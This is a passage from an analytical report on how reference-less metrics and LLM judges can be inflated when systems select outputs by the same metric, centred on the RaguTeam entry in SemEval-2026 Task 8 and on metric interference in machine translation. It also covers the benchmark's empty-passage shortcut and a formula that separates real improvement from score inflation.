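Human references generally scored poorly. The optimised outputs always outscored them, as expected, but so did many systems that hadn't been optimised for the metric. In German-to-English translation, only one WMT system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translation. Nearly all the summarisation systems outscored the human summaries on QuestEval.

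COMET-QE showed less of this bias. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that Prism-src and QuestEval were trained on data similar to that used for the systems they score, and so give higher scores to the patterns those systems produce. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

#### Metrics as hidden references

Deutsch and colleagues also tested whether a reference-less metric amounts to a comparison with its own favourite output. They took the output that their search had found for each input and used it as a pseudo-reference, a machine-written stand-in for a human reference. They then scored every system by its similarity to the pseudo-references, and correlated these scores with the original metric's scores at the system level:

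| Metric | Similarity measured with | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 |

BERTScore compares embeddings, and QAEval checks whether a text answers questions drawn from the reference. The high correlations suggest that a system scores well on these metrics largely by resembling the output each metric rates highest. A system that improves on that output may lose points for differing from it.

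But these are the strongest pairings. With other measures of similarity, Deutsch and colleagues still found most averages between 0.74 and 0.88, but the lowest, for QuestEval with reranked summaries and BERTScore, was 0.49. The equivalence is therefore rough and depends on the measure of similarity.

All these results are from 2022 and concern metrics that researchers have since improved on. None of them covers RL_F or a prompted LLM judge. The argument applies to any function of x and y, but the effects could be much larger or smaller for current metrics.

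### Objections

#### Nobody asked people

Deutsch and colleagues measured the quality of the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics, because a fair human comparison would have required rating all the competing systems again. They acknowledge this as a limitation, which matters because a reference-based metric penalises a good translation worded differently from the reference.

Newer work fills part of the gap. For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built pseudo-references for WMT26 by reranking. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, and reference-less metrics helped to choose one translation of each document.

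A language detector flagged their first selector's choice as being in the wrong language for 154 documents, though nine of these were false alarms. Of 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics had scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh.

Kanojia and colleagues then added a penalty for the wrong language, and WMT's human evaluators rated the new selection on a scale from 0 to 100. The results depended on which model had written the chosen translation:

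- Where the selector had kept a translation by a leading general-purpose model, the ratings were within two points of the strongest systems in the contest.
- Where it had kept one by a smaller model specialised in translation, they were 14 to 17 points lower than the strongest systems.

The two groups of documents were about equally hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in the contest, scored 82.8 on one and 82.5 on the other. The loss therefore came from the selection. This result supports Deutsch and colleagues with human ratings and newer metrics, but it also shows that choosing by a reference-less score doesn't always produce poor text.

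A better judge should lose less when choosing among outputs. Wu and colleagues tested several judges on sets of eight translations with known human ratings. A random choice would pick the best translation 12.5% of the time. For English to Chinese, CometKiwi-23-XXL, an older metric, picked it 14.1% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 20.2% of the time. For English to Russian, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 36%. Gemini usually missed the best translation, but it was clearly better than chance.

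#### The references may really have been worse

If a metric scores human references below machine output, the machine output might be better. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at WMT evaluations in which experts had marked the errors in both human and machine translations. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

This doesn't justify Prism-src's score in the hangover example, where the human translation is plainly right. The systems in the 2022 experiments also date from 2019, when human references were probably better than system outputs. But a similar result today would be much weaker evidence of bias. The evidence from MTRAG is of intermediate strength, since its annotators preferred the human answers, but only over those from two 2024 models.

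#### The rankings may survive

Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had already looked for this kind of bias in a larger version of Prism-src. They measured how closely each WMT system's output resembled translations produced by the metric's own model. A biased metric would have ranked the most similar systems higher than people did, and the least similar ones lower. They found errors in both directions and no clear pattern.

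The metric also ranked systems well, correctly ordering 88% of the 885 pairs of systems that people had found significantly different. BLEU, a standard reference-based metric, ordered 87% correctly. The metric's underlying model produced translations of only middling quality, so a metric can rank systems that are better than the model it uses. This seems unlikely on Deutsch and colleagues' account.

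Deutsch and colleagues reply that their high correlations do show a bias towards similar outputs, and that Agrawal and colleagues only failed to find harm to the rankings. Ito and colleagues discuss the two papers together in their survey and call for further investigation.

The pseudo-references of Kanojia and colleagues suggest that both sides can be right. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of them and scored highest on character overlap with them, although human evaluators ranked it eighth. Yet on the documents that also had a human reference, ranking 30 systems by the pseudo-references agreed with human judgements as well as ranking them by the human reference did (Kendall's tau-b of 0.83 and 0.82). An overall ranking can therefore be sound while one system, which in a contest may be the winner, benefits from a large bias.

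The findings of Agrawal and colleagues leave the question of leakage open for a more basic reason. They tested whether the metric treats systems fairly when their similarity to it varies by chance, but they didn't test systems that had used the metric to choose their outputs. A metric that is fair in the first case could still be unfair in the second.

#### Faithfulness has no reference to begin with

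Deutsch and colleagues recommend paying people to write references where they are missing, instead of relying on a reference-less metric. This is reasonable advice for translation quality, but it helps less with faithfulness, because a human-written answer shows only one way of being faithful to the passages.

They concede this point. They name the faithfulness of a summary and the fluency of a translation as qualities for which a reference has no obvious benefit, and they don't want to abandon reference-less evaluation of them. They also admit that they have no alternative that avoids the problems they describe, and that finding one may be impossible.

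### Scores as diagnostics

They propose using such scores as diagnostics, to understand how a system behaves, and not trying to maximise them. Their example is a language model that measures a summary's fluency by the probability it assigns to the text. This score is useful to report, but if researchers treated it as the goal, the most fluent summariser would by definition be the language model that does the measuring.

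They see quality estimation in translation as a good example to follow. Reference-less scores in that field flag translations that a person should correct or that contain a dangerous error, and aren't meant to rank systems. RL_F can be used similarly, since a developer can look into the statements that fail its check.

The advice is hard to follow in a contest that rewards a high score. In MTRAGEval, a team that uses RL_F only as a diagnostic may rank below a team that uses RL_F to select its answers.

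## SemEval-2026 Task 8: a winning system that scored its own candidates

RaguTeam, a group from Novosibirsk State University, won Task B of MTRAGEval. It had seven language models answer each question, then submitted the answer that another model rated most faithful. Its official score was 0.7827, while the organisers' best baseline, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6390. In their paper on the system, Bondarenko and colleagues wrote that this kind of selection might leak the metric.

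Their figures suggest that selection produced only a small part of the lead, perhaps 0.02 out of 0.14. Giving a fixed refusal to questions without passages probably contributed more.

### The rules

*SemEval-2026 Task 8*, the organisers' overview (Rosenthal, Shah and colleagues, 2026), reports 107 registered teams and 92 submissions across the three tasks. The 26 teams in Task B had the public scoring scripts while they worked on the test questions. IBM scored only one run per team, because LLM judges are expensive to run, and ranked the teams by the harmonic mean of the three scores.

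The organisers told teams which domain each question came from, but not whether it was answerable. IBM's proposal banned one model, Mixtral 8x7B, because it had generated answers while the benchmark was being built. The proposal offered the scripts for use on development data. Neither the proposal nor the contest page forbids running them, or any other judge, on answers to the test questions.

The Task B test set had 507 questions:

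| Type of question | Number | Counted in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 285 | Yes |
| Partially answerable | 47 | Yes |
| Unanswerable | 97 | Yes |
| Underspecified (the system should ask what the user means) | 78 | No |

The ranking is therefore based on 429 questions. Bondarenko and colleagues' breakdown by model covers 424 of them because it omits five answers from rarely chosen models.

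### The official judge

The organisers probably computed the official RL_F with GPT-OSS-120B. Their overview names MTRAG-UN as the test benchmark, and Rosenthal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini to score models on that benchmark. This isn't certain, because Bondarenko and colleagues describe the official scores as "multi-judge", though they may only mean RB_llm, which combines several judges.

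Which model was the official judge matters because RaguTeam used GPT-4o-mini to judge and select its answers, and that selection inflates the official RL_F only through mistakes that both judges make.

Bondarenko and colleagues checked how well GPT-4o-mini's scores correlate with the organisers' scores. Spearman's coefficient was 0.89 before the adjustment for refusals and 0.95 after it. The adjustment replaces many scores with exactly 0 or 1, and two judges that detect the same refusals will agree on all of those, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the judges agree more about faithfulness.

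The paper doesn't specify whether the coefficients were calculated from single answers or system averages. Either way, they don't measure how well GPT-4o-mini predicts which of seven answers to the same question the official judge would prefer.

### How the system worked

For each question, the system took four steps:

1. Seven models each wrote an answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B received detailed instructions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5-32B and the team's own small model, Meno-Lite-0.1, received simpler instructions and four worked examples.
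2. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the passages supported all its claims.
3. The system kept the answer with the highest rating. If several tied, it used the models' scores on validation data to choose between them.
4. If the question came with no passages, the system replaced the answer with "I don't have an answer."

The rating in step 2 is a single direct judgement, not RL_F, but both aim to measure the same property.

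The instructions also favoured high faithfulness scores before any selection took place. The team had Gemini study conversations from the training data and summarise how the answers were written. One resulting instruction tells the model to copy phrases and sentence structures verbatim from the passages. An answer that follows it should score well on RL_F and on the part of RB_alg that measures similarity to the passages.

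On 96 validation questions, these instructions raised the overall score from 0.721 to 0.757. Gemini then revised them to encourage more helpful answers, and the score fell to 0.648, mainly because models stopped refusing unanswerable questions. The team kept the earlier version.

#### Which answers the judge chose

The judge had a real choice on the 332 questions with passages that counted in the ranking. It chose very unevenly:

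| Model | Answers submitted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 285 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 28 |
| GLM-4.6 | 12 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 | 2 |
| Llama and Qwen models | 5 |

One model produced 86% of these answers. The system used only 12 answers from GLM-4.6, which had the best overall score of any single model in the team's tests.

Ties may be part of the reason. Good models often write answers with no unsupported claims, so GPT-4o-mini may have given several candidates the top mark. The tie-break would then repeatedly favour the same model. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so we can't tell how often the faithfulness rating, rather than the tie-break, determined the choice.

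### What selection added

Bondarenko and colleagues compared judge selection with a random choice among the same candidates. These are the results on the 285 answerable questions:

| Method | Overall score | RL_F |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chooses | 0.785 | 0.998 |
| Random choice | 0.760 | 0.922 |
| Best single model (GLM-4.6 with worked examples) | 0.782 | not reported |

Selection gained 0.025 over a random choice but only 0.003 over the best single model. A random choice should score about as well as the average candidate, and the much weaker Meno-Lite-0.1 lowers that average. The team could therefore have gained most of the 0.025 by using one good model for the whole test.

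#### Who graded these answers

The paper doesn't name the judge that produced the table's scores, but it was almost certainly GPT-4o-mini. The organisers' RL_F scores for the selected answers to answerable questions average about 0.95, so the 0.998 can't be theirs.

The 0.998 score is partly circular because GPT-4o-mini selected the answers it rated most faithful and then graded those same answers for faithfulness. A near-perfect result was likely even if some of its ratings were wrong.

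The fall from 0.998 to 0.95 has two possible explanations. The official judge may be stricter with all answers, or selection may have favoured answers that GPT-4o-mini had overrated. The official RL_F of a random choice would help separate them:

- If it was also about 0.05 lower, at 0.87, the official judge would confirm the full gain of nearly 0.08.
- If it was still 0.92, the gain would shrink to 0.03.

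The paper has no such figure, since the organisers scored only the submitted answers.

#### A sign that some of the gain is real

The reference-based scores, RB_alg and RB_llm, seem to have improved slightly too. A random choice lowered the overall score from 0.785 to 0.760, but the drop in RL_F from 0.998 to 0.922 alone would have lowered it only to 0.768.

The team couldn't select on those two scores during the contest because it didn't have the reference answers, so an improvement in them is better evidence of quality than an improvement in RL_F. But the improvement is small, and both scores also partly reward closeness to the passages.

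### Which numbers can be compared

The paper mixes official scores with the team's own:

| Result | Score | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|
| RaguTeam, overall | 0.7827 | Organisers |
| GPT-OSS-120B baseline, overall | 0.6390 | Organisers |
| RaguTeam, RL_F | 0.93 | Organisers |
| RaguTeam, overall | 0.819 | Team, with GPT-4o-mini |
| RaguTeam, RL_F | 0.98 | Team, with GPT-4o-mini |
| GLM-4.6 alone, overall | 0.748 | Not stated, probably the team |
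| Judge selection, random choice and best single model on answerable questions | 0.785, 0.760, 0.782 | Not stated, almost certainly the team |

RaguTeam's 0.7827 can be fairly compared with the baseline's 0.6390 because the organisers scored both. Bondarenko and colleagues also compare the official 0.783 with GLM-4.6's 0.748, and conclude that model diversity matters more than the size of any single model. This second comparison is unreliable because the two scores probably come from different judges.

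RaguTeam's RB_alg was 0.71 in its own tests and 0.64 in the official results. RB_alg uses an LLM only to detect refusals, so a stricter faithfulness judge can't explain the drop. The team's scoring must have differed from the organisers' in some other way, perhaps in software settings or in which answers counted as refusals. The drop in RB_alg accounts for most of the fall in the overall score from 0.819 to 0.783. The drop in RL_F from 0.98 to 0.93 accounts for only about 0.01 of it.

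#### Selection against the best single model

Comparing GLM-4.6's 0.748 with the ensemble's own-judge score of 0.819 looks safer, but the two figures don't seem to cover the same questions. The paper gives scores for each type of question, which make it possible to estimate what the total should be. These estimates give GLM-4.6 the fixed refusal on unanswerable questions, and assume that the ensemble scores 0.62 on partially answerable ones, as Gemini does alone:

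| System | Estimate without underspecified questions | Estimate with them | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.748 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.819 |

The published scores of the four single models with complete figures in the paper (GLM-4.6, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite-0.1) fit only if they include the 78 underspecified questions, on which every model did badly, whereas the ensemble's score fits only if it excludes them.

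GLM-4.6 with the fixed refusal would therefore have nearly matched the ensemble on the same questions. The two were also only 0.003 apart on answerable questions. Bondarenko and colleagues present that result as proof that the ensemble's advantage doesn't depend on the fixed refusal, but a difference that small over 285 questions could easily be chance.

### The empty-passage shortcut

All 97 unanswerable questions in Task B came with an empty list of passages. A system could recognise them without reading anything, and a fixed refusal earned full marks on all three scores. Bondarenko and colleagues used this shortcut but call it the most serious flaw in the benchmark. In real use, a search engine nearly always returns passages, so a system has to work out whether they contain the answer.

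Models without the rule often failed to refuse. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 79% of these questions, Meno-Lite-0.1 54% and Qwen2.5-32B only 24%. The organisers' scores for RaguTeam's submitted answers make it possible to estimate what the system would have scored at those rates, with all its other answers unchanged:

| Refusal rate on the 97 questions | Estimated overall score |
|---|---|
| 100% (the fixed refusal) | 0.79 |
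| 79% (as Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 0.74 |
| 54% (as Meno-Lite-0.1) | 0.68 |
| 24% (as Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.61 |

The first row is slightly above the official 0.7827 because of rounding and the five missing answers. At Qwen2.5-32B's refusal rate, the system would have scored below the best baseline.

The rule was therefore worth between 0.05 and 0.18, depending on how many of the submitted answers would otherwise have been refusals. Most of those answers would probably have come from Gemini, and the paper doesn't give Gemini's refusal rate.

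### How much of the lead selection explains

RaguTeam led the best baseline by 0.144. Two rough calculations suggest that selection contributed between a tenth and a seventh of this:

- **From the overall scores.** Selection gained 0.025 over a random choice on answerable questions. If it gained as much on partially answerable ones, and nothing on the 97 fixed refusals, the gain over all 429 questions is 0.025 × 332/429, or about 0.02.
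- **From RL_F alone.** The gain in RL_F was 0.076 by the team's judge, or about 0.06 over all 429 questions. Lowering the official RL_F from 0.93 to 0.87 would reduce the overall score by about 0.015.

Both calculations rely on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, which may overstate the gain. They also compare selection with a random choice among all seven models. Selection gained almost nothing over submitting GLM-4.6 throughout.

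RaguTeam would still beat the baseline even if the error were much larger. With the other two scores unchanged, its RL_F would have to fall from 0.93 to about 0.5 before its overall score dropped to the baseline's 0.639. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which limits how much a team can gain by raising its highest score, and RaguTeam's highest was RL_F.

Stronger models and better instructions probably explain much of the rest. In the team's tests, five of the seven models scored above 0.70 on their own, although those figures aren't directly comparable with the official baseline.

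A gain of 0.02 is a small part of the lead over the baseline, but it could decide first place if the runner-up was within 0.02 of the winner.

### More faithful than human answers

RaguTeam's official RL_F of 0.93 is higher than the 0.87 that human-written reference answers got on MTRAG and the 0.85 they got on MTRAG-UN. But these averages include different shares of refusals. Unanswerable questions make up 23% of the scored questions in Task B and about 7% of MTRAG. RaguTeam got a perfect score on every unanswerable question in Task B.

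Separating the types of question removes this advantage:

| Answers | Answerable | Partially answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Human references, MTRAG | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| RaguTeam, official scores in Task B | 0.95 | 0.73 |

RaguTeam still scores 0.07 higher on answerable questions. The data differ, and the judge probably does too, so the exact gap means little. Splitting the human RL_F scores by answerability would have allowed a closer comparison, but Rosenthal and colleagues don't do this.

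Scores above those of careful human writers resemble the results of Deutsch and colleagues, whose searches always found outputs that the metrics scored higher than human references. They don't prove leakage here, because RaguTeam's instructions could produce the same pattern without any selection. A checker has little to reject in an answer that copies phrases from the passages, but it may reject a human writer's paraphrase, obvious inference or reference to an earlier turn.

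Some reference answers may also be wrong. Bondarenko and colleagues used several LLMs to check them against the passages and found that a notable fraction were misleading or incorrect. One answer confused the data retention period of IBM's cloud storage with that of its Watson Assistant.

The order reverses on RB_llm, which also covers completeness and appropriateness. The human references scored 0.95 on MTRAG and 0.96 on MTRAG-UN, while RaguTeam scored 0.84. RB_llm favours the references by design because it compares answers with them. Still, RaguTeam's high faithfulness doesn't mean its answers were better than the human ones. The organisers planned human ratings only for Task C, so they weren't going to test this in Task B.

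### Where the judge chose badly

#### Underspecified questions

One user asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered and ended, but the passages described several seasons. The system should have asked which one the user meant, but it listed the dates of several. That answer may be faithful to the passages, in which case the judge's faithfulness check would not rule it out.

Bondarenko and colleagues found that the ensemble scored 0.367 on underspecified questions, while GLM-4.6 with worked examples scored 0.381. They suggest that the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. The difference in scores is small, and judge selection still beat random choice, which scored 0.348.

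The larger missed opportunity was Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.566 on the underspecified questions, probably because it asked for clarification more often. A selector that recognised when clarification was needed could have chosen its answers. This weakness didn't affect RaguTeam's rank because the organisers left these questions out of the leaderboard.

#### Partially answerable questions

On these questions, a system should give what the passages contain and admit what is missing. The organisers' scores for the selected answers were much lower here:

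| Selected answers | Number | RL_F | RB_llm | RB_alg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, answerable | 253 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Gemini, partially answerable | 32 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, partially answerable | 8 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o-mini had rated each of the 32 Gemini answers at least as faithful as the six alternatives, yet their official RL_F averaged only 0.64. Some may have been refusals, which score 0 when the passages contain part of the answer. The two judges may have disagreed on others.

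Bondarenko and colleagues suggest giving Haiku more weight on such questions. Eight answers are too few to support this, especially as the judge chose them because they looked good. The judge may have chosen Haiku on easier questions.

### What the team concluded

Bondarenko and colleagues write that it is unclear whether choosing answers by RL_F brings "genuine quality improvement or partial metric leakage". They list this among the benchmark's limitations, although their own system selected answers with a closely related score.

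Their uncertainty is reasonable. The ablation shows that the judge selected answers that it rated higher, and the reference-based scores suggest that these answers were also slightly better in other ways. But no person compared the selected answers with the rejected ones.

They also warn that range restriction can make metrics look better than they are, which also applies to their own correlations of 0.89 and 0.95 between judges. Their seven models scored between 0.59 and 0.75 overall, but the candidates that mattered most for selection came from the top few models, whose scores were close together.

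### Other teams

Other entrants worked on faithfulness at different stages. In *UTRAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Zhou and Lin (2026) fine-tuned their answering model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Training can also adapt a model to a metric, but it doesn't require scoring any answers to the test questions.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, combined LLM reranking with what they call faithfulness control. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, entered all three tasks.

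Much of the work on Task C went into finding better passages. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) combined several kinds of search and rewrote the user's question. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) rewrote the last question so that it made sense without the conversation, searched for passages, and had an LLM rerank them before another model wrote the answer. Reranking happens before an answer exists to score, so it doesn't select answers for faithfulness as RaguTeam's judge did.

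The uva-irlab team reported higher faithfulness with the passages it retrieved than with the reference passages. Rosenthal and colleagues found the opposite on MTRAG-UN, where all 13 models had a lower RL_F with retrieved passages. An answer can follow irrelevant passages closely, so uva-irlab's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its search found better evidence than the annotators did.

Elchafei and colleagues had the opposite problem in Task C. Their RL_F was only 0.27, whereas the 13 models on MTRAG-UN scored between 0.46 and 0.60 with retrieved passages. Yet their RB_llm of 0.65 matched the best of these models.

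Their system searched small pieces of text but gave the answering model the larger sections around them. If the official judge was given only some of that text, it would have marked claims from the rest as unsupported. This is a guess, but it would explain why answers that compared well with the references scored so badly on faithfulness.

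## Real improvement or inflated score

RaguTeam's selected answers scored higher than answers picked at random from the same candidates. Either they were more faithful, or the judge overrated them, or both.

### The two positions

One defense of selection is that it is a sensible way to build a chatbot. Suppose a bank's system writes seven answers to a customer's question and shows the one that a judge rates as best supported by the bank's help pages. If the judge does better than chance, customers will see fewer invented claims, which the bank would want even without a contest. On this view, the higher score reflects a real improvement in the system.

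Even if all of this is true, the score is still open to objection. A judge that chose the answers has probably overrated many of them, so its score is no longer an independent measurement. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) compares using the same approach to produce and evaluate results with a fifth-grader grading their own essays.

When the same judge selects answers and then scores them, a good judge distorts the scores less than a poor one, and a judge that made no mistakes would not distort them at all. Dietz's further claim that the failure has nothing to do with the quality of the underlying LLM is therefore too strong for selection.

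The two positions are compatible, because a score can rise by more than the answers improve. For example, an answer set can improve by 0.03 while its score rises by 0.08. The useful question is how much of a given rise is real improvement rather than error.

### How a gain divides

Call the score that chooses the answers J, and call any other score of the same answers S. S could be the organisers' metric, a human rating or the answers' true faithfulness. A system writes N candidates for each question and keeps the one with the highest J. Three steps give the expected gain on S:

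1. Measure J in units of its own spread (its standard deviation) among the candidates. If J follows a normal distribution, the chosen candidate is on average c_N spreads above the mean, where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let r(J, S) be the correlation between J and S among answers to the same question. If the relation is a straight line, a candidate one spread above the mean on J is on average r spreads above the mean on S.
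3. The chosen candidate is therefore on average r × c_N spreads above the mean on S.

In the original units:

expected gain on S ≈ r(J, S) × c_N × (spread of S)

| Candidates (N) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_N | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

#### A worked example

Suppose a team writes seven answers per question, and that the average answer scores 0.80 on the team's judge, on the official metric and in true faithfulness. The correlations and spreads below are invented:

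| Score | Correlation with J | Spread | Expected gain | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's judge (J) | 1 | 0.08 | 1 × 1.35 × 0.08 = 0.11 | 0.91 |
| The official metric | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.7 × 1.35 × 0.08 = 0.08 | 0.88 |
| True faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 × 1.35 × 0.04 = 0.03 | 0.83 |

About a third of the rise in the official score reflects more faithful answers. The rest comes from mistakes that the official metric shares with the team's judge.

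In this model, inflation comes only from mistakes that the two judges share. Each score is true faithfulness plus an error unrelated to it. If the two judges' errors were also unrelated to each other, the correlation between the scores would be 0.25 instead of 0.7. The expected gain on the official metric would then be 0.25 × 1.35 × 0.08, or about 0.03, the same as the gain in true faithfulness. An official score can therefore be trustworthy after selection if the official judge makes different mistakes from the judge that chose the answers.

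Generating more candidates increases all three gains by the same proportion. With 20 candidates instead of seven, each gain grows by 38%, so the answers get better and the official score becomes more inflated.

#### When the formula fails

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The correlations and spreads must come from answers to the same question, not from a pool of answers to many questions.
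- The candidates must be of similar quality on average. If seven different models write them, as in RaguTeam's system, some of the gain comes simply from choosing the better models more often.
- S must rise steadily with J. This fails if the very highest scores go to answers with a flaw that the judge misses, and true quality can then fall as the number of candidates grows.
- J must have room to rise. With 100 candidates, the formula would put the average on J in the worked example at 1.00, the highest possible score for a single answer.

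The ceiling matters for faithfulness scores because a random choice can already score close to it. In the test by Bondarenko and colleagues, a random choice averaged 0.922 on answerable questions. Selection could add at most 0.078, and it added 0.076.

Suppose four fifths of the candidates in such a test score exactly 1 and the rest score 0.61, which also gives an average of 0.922. The spread is 0.156, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21, which would raise the average to an impossible 1.13. But at least one of the seven candidates almost always scores 1, so the actual gain is 0.078, or half a spread.

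The formula still applies if this observed 0.5 replaces the 1.35. But on average, between five and six of the seven candidates tie for first place, so the judge only removes the worst answers, and the tie-break chooses among the rest.

### How well the formula predicts real selections

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, derives the same result for the case where S is true quality. Landesberg expresses it as recovery, the share of the best possible gain that a judge achieves:

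recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random choice)

A perfect judge would gain c_N spreads and a real one gains r × c_N, so the expected recovery is r, which is 50% in the worked example.

Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and each response had a reference score that Landesberg treats as its true quality. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

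The formula predicts a recovery of 27%, but the actual recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Ties explain at least part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings on its 100-point scale, so two responses to the same prompt got the same rating about two thirds of the time. Landesberg also tested five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts:

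| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery stays close to the correlation within a prompt, as the formula predicts, and is always well below the correlation over all responses. The judges differ greatly, but GPT-5.2 achieved more than two thirds of the possible gain, so a strong judge can make selection well worth doing. However, these judges rated general quality, and Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for that quality.

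Selection can also fail when the candidates are too similar. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg took several responses from a single model. The judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is too small to give a reliable figure, but it shows how a judge can have a fairly high overall correlation and still provide almost no benefit.

Recalibrating a judge that is too generous doesn't help, because rescaling its ratings doesn't change which candidate is rated highest. In Landesberg's tests, such rescaling raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged.

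In one test, asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised recovery between pairs from 21% to 61%, mainly because the judge declared far fewer ties. But when Landesberg compared all four candidates in pairs under a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate ratings.

### Metric interference in translation

Landesberg measured how selection affects quality, but not how it affects the scores of other metrics. Machine translation has the most evidence on this, because researchers there have chosen outputs by metric for years. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, and indirect if it influences the model's training.

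In their main test of direct interference, the model Tower-v2-7B wrote 20 candidate translations of each English text into Chinese, and a metric chose one. The metrics they used for choosing need a reference, so the other candidates stood in for it (the minimum Bayes risk method described earlier). The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next word. Higher is better in every column:

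| Translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| Chosen by chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 |

COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are trained neural metrics, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier calibration under which people should prefer the winner more than 90% of the time when COMET differs by this much, but they believe interference makes this figure too high.

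The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF penalises a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. The candidates also came from random sampling, which tends to produce less conventional wording than the baseline's greedy decoding, so some of the fall may be due to sampling rather than to selection by COMET. Scoring a random choice among the 20 candidates would have separated the two effects.

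#### LLM judges and related metrics

The same happened with LLM judges. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, to choose among candidate Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Choosing with InstructScore, another LLM judge, also raised its score and lowered COMET and chrF.

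Each LLM judge scored the translations the other had selected slightly higher than the greedy translations, but COMET and chrF both scored the greedy ones higher. Someone who checked one judge's selections with the other judge would have concluded that the translations had improved.

Trained metrics can also mislead in this way. In the table above, choosing translations by COMET also raised their scores on CometKiwi, its reference-less relative. Choosing by either COMET or BLEURT raised the score on the other metric above that of greedy decoding in three of the four language directions, and lowered it slightly in the fourth, English to Chinese.

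The scores of single translations show the distortion more clearly. Pombal and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller Tower model, neither of which had used a metric to choose its output, and found that COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of the translations. When they compared translations chosen with COMET to greedy ones, COMET rose but chrF did not in about a third of cases. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, but less.

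They found the same distortion between COMET and human scores in data from WMT's 2024 contest. A Tower system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

Switching to another metric didn't solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues checked how well each metric agreed with people on comparisons between this system and its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET reached 0.83 despite having chosen the outputs. Two newer metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, each reached 0.82. (Pombal and colleagues also propose a statistical correction called MintAdjust.)

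Switching to a different metric therefore only partly solves the problem. A new metric helps to the extent that its errors are unrelated to the old one's, and metrics with similar training data and designs often make similar errors.

Interference can accompany a real improvement. In a test of indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 examples, selected from a pool of 10 million either at random or by a metric. For English to Chinese, examples chosen by CometKiwi raised scores on all nine metrics, including chrF, so the data probably was better. But each of the three metrics used as filters gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

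#### What human raters found

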